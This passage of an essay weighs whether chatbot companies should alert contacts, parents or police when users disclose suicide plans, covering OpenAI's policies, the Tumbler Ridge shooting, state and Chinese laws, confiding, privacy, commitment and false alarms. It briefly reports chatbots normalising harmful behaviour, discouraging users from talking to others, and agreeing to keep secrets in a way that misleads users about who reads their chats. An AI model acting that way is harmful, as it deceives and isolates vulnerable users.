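Reiley overstated the law when she told Hepburn that human therapists must "alert civil authorities" about a suicide plan. In an August 2025 policy statement, which Saltz and Leibowicz quote, OpenAI said it may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. Trusted Contact has since allowed OpenAI to tell a friend or relative about self-harm, but not the police.

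A mass shooting in Canada tested the policy on threats to others. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company decided the messages did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning". It suspended her account instead, and she continued using other accounts. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. It has since told the Canadian government that it would report the same exchanges under its revised rules.

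The failure came after the software had detected the danger and people had discussed it. No Canadian law required the company to report, and it had set its own threshold for doing so. Even if OpenAI applied an imminence test to self-harm, a suicide plan dated several weeks ahead could also fail it.

Lior, a law professor, would replace that discretion with a narrow legal duty to protect or warn, modelled on the *Tarasoff* ruling about patients who threaten others. The duty would apply when a company's own systems had flagged a conversation as dangerous. Depending on the case, the company might have to restrict the account, alert the authorities or tell an emergency contact. Courts would ask whether the company acted reasonably, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a chatbot is a defective product.

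Lior also acknowledges that violence is hard to predict, even for clinicians, and that a broad duty could encourage surveillance or tempt companies to stop monitoring users to avoid learning of dangers. For users who endanger only themselves, Lior suggests that adults may need to name an emergency contact.

An obstacle to this extension to self-harm is *Bellah v. Greenson*, which rejected a duty to warn a suicidal patient's parents. Lior's best answer is that a chatbot company owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist owes patients. That helps the legal argument, but users may confide in a chatbot precisely because they expect it to tell no one.

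Clinicians who want stronger safeguards do not necessarily want the police involved. Whiteside's coalition of suicide-prevention specialists wrote to OpenAI and other companies asking them to use proven methods such as safety planning and to avoid "carceral responses". That term usually covers police and forced hospitalisation.

### What the law requires

Reiley thinks change "has to come via legislation", because companies will not voluntarily do anything that slows their audience growth. She told NPR that people in meetings keep saying a New York sandwich is more regulated than a chatbot, a comparison she finds a little exaggerated but "pretty apt". OpenAI launched Trusted Contact without any law requiring it, which counts somewhat against her prediction, though an opt-in feature drives away few users. She opposes a blanket ban for under-18s as unrealistic. In her essay, she also wants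 companies to work with "experts in suicidology", and Whiteside's letter is the closest that field has come to a set of standards.

New York already prohibits operating an "AI companion" without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The protocol must include a notice referring the user to crisis services such as 988. The full section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, does not require the operator to notify anyone else. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law took effect on 5 November 2025 and carries a maximum penalty of $15,000 a day.

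California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is similar. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises it, operators must have a protocol to keep their companion chatbots from producing suicide content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, though this count will not show whether anyone used them.

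Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain something like a human relationship. ChatGPT acting as Harry arguably qualifies, though a court might find that a general-purpose assistant does not.

Other states have followed the same model. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026. All twelve require operators to try to refer suicidal users to crisis resources, and the survey mentions no duty to tell a third person.

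California may go further for children. As amended in June 2026, SB 1119 would require operators to notify a parent within 12 hours when a linked child's account shows a substantial risk of serious harm. The Assembly passed the bill on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). In September, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a set of child-safety bills that limit chatbot sessions. If the parental alert became law as drafted in June, operators have until 1 July 2027 to build it.

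Since 15 July 2026, Chinese law has required providers of companion services to promptly contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if they detect suicidal intent, as Latham & Watkins explain. Providers must ask for these contact details in their service agreements. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering tools, and they probably do not apply to foreign companies. The maximum fine is about $30,000.

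### Sophie's November message

None of these remedies was in place when Sophie told ChatGPT about her plan in November 2024, but each can be applied to the message she wrote.

| Remedy | What would have happened | Would it have reached anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to write a note | Nothing, since she was not asking for one | No |
| Compulsory safety plan | The rough date might have triggered it, and she could have filled it in alone | Only if she had called someone on it |
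| Human handover | A counsellor could have asked how firm the date was | A trained stranger, if she had stayed in the chat |
| Trusted Contact | An automated flag, then a human review | Only if her contact had accepted and the reviewers thought the concern serious |
| Alerts to parents | Nothing, since she was 29 | No |
| OpenAI's policy on police | No referral, because she threatened only herself | No |
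| Lior's duty, extended to self-harm | OpenAI would have had to take a reasonable step | Possibly an emergency contact |
| New York's and California's laws | A notice with a crisis line, which ChatGPT gave her at some point anyway | Only if she had called it |
| China's rule | The provider would have had to tell her emergency contact | Yes, if the rule covered ChatGPT and her contact details worked |

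The remedies most likely to have reached Sophie's family or a friend all require the user to have named a contact beforehand. Someone who pastes in a prompt telling a chatbot to keep her secrets is unlikely to add a contact in the settings. The Chinese rule avoids this problem by asking for one in the service agreement, before the user has anything to hide. Sophie also used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters, and if it had asked for an emergency contact when she signed up, she might well have named a parent or her best friend.

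## Objections: confiding, privacy, autonomy and false alarms

If ChatGPT had stored a parent's phone number, and Sophie had known that OpenAI might use it, she might never have mentioned her plan. Every remedy that brings in another person depends on users continuing to confide when they know that person may be contacted.

### Would people still confide?

Stacey Freedenthal, the clinical social worker who responded to Reiley on Speaking of Suicide, writes that if ChatGPT starts notifying the police, hotline staff or anyone else, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it". She would consider that a loss for people who can't share such thoughts with another human being. She thinks confiding in the chatbot is better than being entirely alone, provided it gives no harmful advice.

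Freedenthal shows how old this kind of secrecy is by quoting an 1865 medical text about a patient who stops voicing her suicidal thoughts because she has noticed that people watch her when she does. Reiley allows in her essay that Sophie may have had a similar motive.

Research on therapy patients supports the objection. In *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, Blanchard (2017) cites his earlier work with Barry Farber, in which 31% of 547 therapy clients admitted lying to a therapist about suicidal thoughts. He then studied why 107 clients had hidden such thoughts. Nearly three-quarters cited practical consequences, above all involuntary commitment, while shame and embarrassment were secondary. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), a journal article on 66 of these clients, nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced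 or controlled.

Many of these clients expected that even mild suicidal thoughts would put them in hospital, which overstates what the law allows. A therapist can correct this by explaining what would and would not lead to commitment, and a chatbot company could similarly publish its threshold for escalation.

People also hide suicidal thoughts for reasons other than fear of consequences. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had thought about suicide at some point in their lives. The most common type of reason for concealment, at 35.6%, was a negative inner experience. The share who had hidden their suicidal thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. That gap suggests that concealment depends heavily on culture or on how each health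 system treats people who speak up, though the survey can't separate the two.

People may also be franker with software. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later.

Laws imposing a duty to warn or protect offer the closest thing to a test of what happens when therapists must break confidentiality. States adopted these laws at different times and in different forms, and Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used that variation to estimate their effect on homicide. He found that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by about 5%. His explanation is that some patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence.

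That is a surprisingly large effect for laws that apply only to patients who threaten someone in front of a therapist, and Edwards inferred the mechanism without observing it. His earlier paper, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013), is closer to Reiley's subject. It found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws but no effect among adults. The laws concern threats to other people, so neither result shows what a duty to report suicide plans would do. Sophie was an adult, though, and the adult result does not support the objection.

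### What chatbot users say

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 21% said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One person in this group cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to look after him if the respondent were hospitalized.

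These answers complicate the choice of whom to alert. Texting a friend or parent avoids much of the fear of hospital that Blanchard documented, but it involves people close to the user, which most of these users were trying to avoid. Sophie dreaded what her death would do to her family, and she may also have dreaded confiding in them.

The researchers also asked participants to rank six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to. Participants split on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% last. The researchers then subtracted each person's average rank for the three replies that offered resources or a human from their average rank for the three that continued the conversation, so a positive score means a preference for resources or a human. The score averaged 1.30 among people without recent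 suicidal thoughts, 0.54 among those with them, and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that the people who may most need escalation are the least inclined to want it. But a score of 0.07 is close to indifference, not opposition. The score combines crisis referrals with human handovers, and participants judged a hypothetical message that contained no plan.

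### How much silence would be too much?

Suppose a share *d* of suicidal users stop confiding once alerts begin. Each of them loses a benefit *b* that confiding gave them, and each user who stays gains an extra benefit *e* from the alerts. The alerts do more good than harm overall only if (1 − *d*) × *e* is greater than *d* × *b*. If half the users stop confiding, the alerts have to help each person who stays more than confiding helped each person who left. If four-fifths stop, the alerts have to do more than four times as much good per person as confiding did.

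Nobody has measured these quantities. The users most determined to keep their secret would probably leave first, so the alerts might miss the people they were designed for. Some would also switch to worse alternatives. A commenter on Freedenthal's post, who uses a chatbot much as he would a therapist, said he would move to an uncensored service or run a model on his own computer.

Reiley's claim that the chatbot displaces human confidants changes the value of *b*. If some of the people who stop confiding in a chatbot tell a friend instead, that change is a gain. Freedenthal acknowledges that critics of chatbots might see it that way.

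The survey gives some reason to worry that chatbots displace human support. Sixteen per cent of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. More than half of all participants said a chatbot had normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Participants whose chatbot had acted like a human therapist were somewhat more likely to use AI in place of human support, though people who already wanted a substitute may have asked the chatbot to act like a therapist.

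Varadarajan and colleagues say their data can't show whether AI replaced other support or was used where there was none. The same uncertainty applies to Sophie, as Reiley said in autumn 2025. Some patients told an app about suicidal thoughts and denied them to an interviewer the next day, which suggests that at least some of what people tell software would otherwise go unsaid.

A chatbot can encourage users to talk to someone without sending an alert. In the survey, participants whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of later contacting someone they trusted. There was no such link for suggestions of professional or crisis support. The survey can't show that the suggestions caused the contact, but a chatbot that helped a user choose a friend and draft a message would do little to discourage candour.

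### Privacy

A company can only notice the few users in danger by monitoring what everyone writes. The technology blog Techdirt made this objection after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. It argues that companies facing liability watch their users more closely and pass the risk to someone else, rather than developing better judgement. Its example is OpenAI's policy on telling the police about imminent threats to others. Techdirt doubts that OpenAI's staff would know when sending police to a suicidal person could get that person killed.

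The example doesn't quite fit Reiley's case because that policy left out self-harm. But the blog was right about the direction OpenAI was heading, since the company launched Trusted Contact within nine months.

One reply is that chats with ChatGPT never had a therapist's confidentiality. No professional code or licensing board protects them, and OpenAI already runs software that looks for signs of suicidal intent. A duty to escalate would add a consequence to this monitoring.

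That reply is correct about the present but doesn't settle what companies should do. Someone could just as well argue that conversations this intimate deserve more legal protection. Software scanning a conversation is also less intrusive than an employee reading it, which is less intrusive than someone texting the user's mother about it.

A better reply is that chatbots could explain the limits of confidentiality before the user says anything, as clinicians do in therapy. Users seem to want this. When the survey participants rated seven qualities in a chatbot's responses, openness about the limits of privacy came second, behind honesty about uncertainty and limitations.

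OpenAI's optional alert for adults partly addresses this. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user gets a notice in the chat whenever the software flags a conversation for human review under the feature. Without that notice, no reviewer reads the conversation and the contact is not alerted. Sophie's prompt, by contrast, told the bot to keep her confidences. A chatbot that agrees to such a request misleads the user about who might read the conversation.

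### Autonomy and force

Adults can generally refuse medical help, and a therapist who wants to override that refusal has to go through the commitment process. Techdirt goes further than most and argues that society has to accept a person's freedom to choose even suicide.

Sophie told ChatGPT that she did not want to carry out her plan, which is a good answer to the autonomy objection. Someone in that position has not made a settled choice for others to respect, and Sophie could still have refused help if a worried friend had called. The objection is much stronger against police visits and involuntary commitment. Reiley mentions in her essay that a human therapist might have arranged commitment, so it matters whether commitment works.

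The best recent evidence is discouraging. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied 16,630 first-time evaluations for involuntary commitment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They could not simply compare the patients doctors committed with those they released, because the committed patients were probably more ill to begin with.

They relied instead on how emergency departments assign cases. A doctor who finishes with one patient takes the most urgent case on the list, so which doctor a patient sees is close to chance. Doctors also differ in how often they commit patients. One committed 11% of the patients evaluated, while 46 committed every one. The researchers compared patients on the same hospital rotation who saw doctors more or less likely to commit them. This let them estimate the effect of commitment on people whom some doctors would commit and others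 would release.

For these borderline patients, commitment raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It also raised the risk of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Emanuel and colleagues found that patients' earnings fell after commitment and that more of them began using homeless shelters. They found no meaningful improvement in outpatient care or in whether patients took their medication.

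*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* estimates that for about 43% of the people whom doctors evaluate, the decision whether to commit them is a judgement call of this kind. It warns against concluding that all commitments do more harm than good. The results come from one county, cover only adults under 65 and don't apply to patients who choose to enter hospital. The measure of self-harm also combines suicides with overdose deaths, some of them accidental.

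Doctors might disagree about a case like the one in Sophie's November message, which gave a distant date and showed her reluctance. The study gives no reason to think that forcing her into hospital then would have made her safer, and some reason to fear it would have made her less safe. The study is not evidence against telling her parents, talking to her about voluntary treatment or making a safety plan.

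A company that takes the gentler step of alerting only a friend can't promise the user that nobody will then call the authorities. In Allegheny County, friends and relatives made almost half of the referrals, and police brought the patients to hospital.

### Minors

The autonomy objection is much weaker for children, whose parents already make many of their medical decisions and can't arrange care without knowing that something is wrong.

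The worry about confiding is at least as serious for teenagers as for adults. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* reports an Australian survey of 513 people aged 16 to 25 who had been suicidal and had seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional that they had been suicidal. The rise in suicides that Edwards linked to duty-to-warn laws appeared only among teenagers. Some young people hide their thoughts from the parents who would receive an alert, perhaps because those parents contribute to their distress.

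The case for telling a responsible adult is stronger when the user is a child, but that adult should not always be a parent. A system for minors would need another recipient, such as a school counsellor, and a reviewer who can judge when to alert that person instead of a parent. The Allegheny study excluded under-18s, so it provides no evidence on whether commitment helps or harms them.

### False alarms

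OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown such signs.

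That is a very large number of people but a tiny fraction of users, so false alarms are common. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

OpenAI has not published its error rates, so the following figures are assumptions. If 0.15% of a million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them, or 1,425. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it produces 9,985 false alarms, and only about one alarm in eight is correct. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, about 59% of alarms are correct.

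Now suppose that trained people review every alarm, approving 90% of the real cases and mistakenly approving 10% of the false ones.

| Per million users in a week | Detector wrongly flags 1% | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 12% | 59% |
| Correct alerts after review | 1,283 | 1,283 |
| False alerts after review | 999 | 100 |
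| Share of alerts that are right | 56% | 93% |

Human review makes alerts far more reliable, but it also dismisses some people who really are showing signs of planning or intent, and it intrudes on privacy. In this example, the reviewers dismiss 142 such people, on top of the 75 whom the software missed. With the weaker detector, seven out of eight conversations that a stranger reads belong to people who had shown no such signs.

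Reviewing the alarms would also require a large staff. Across 900 million users, the weaker detector would raise about 10 million alarms a week, which would take about 21,000 full-time staff to review at five minutes each. The better detector would raise about 2 million and need about 4,500 staff. OpenAI can manage with a small team partly because the adult feature covers only people who have signed up for it. A legal duty covering every user would require either a much larger workforce or a threshold so high that it missed many more people.

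Reiley would limit escalation to explicit plans. This should reduce false alarms, since a stated date is easier to recognise than a dark mood. But not everyone in danger is that direct. OpenAI says signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Sophie's November message was plainer, and a competent detector should have caught it.

Few of the people an alarm correctly flags would otherwise have died. According to Blanchard, around 0.4% of people with suicidal thoughts go on to kill themselves. The figure is presumably higher for people with a plan, but most of them survive too. An alert can still bring help to someone in distress, but a company can't count each correct alert as a life saved.

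The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers, and a rate that is acceptable for a question in the chat would be indefensible for a call to the police. If a chatbot wrongly asks eight people whether they are safe, it annoys a few of them. A mistaken text to a friend is embarrassing and may frighten the friend, which is why OpenAI's sample notification warns that its systems may have misread the conversation. A mistaken police visit can be dangerous, and if it leads to involuntary commitment, that may leave the person worse off.
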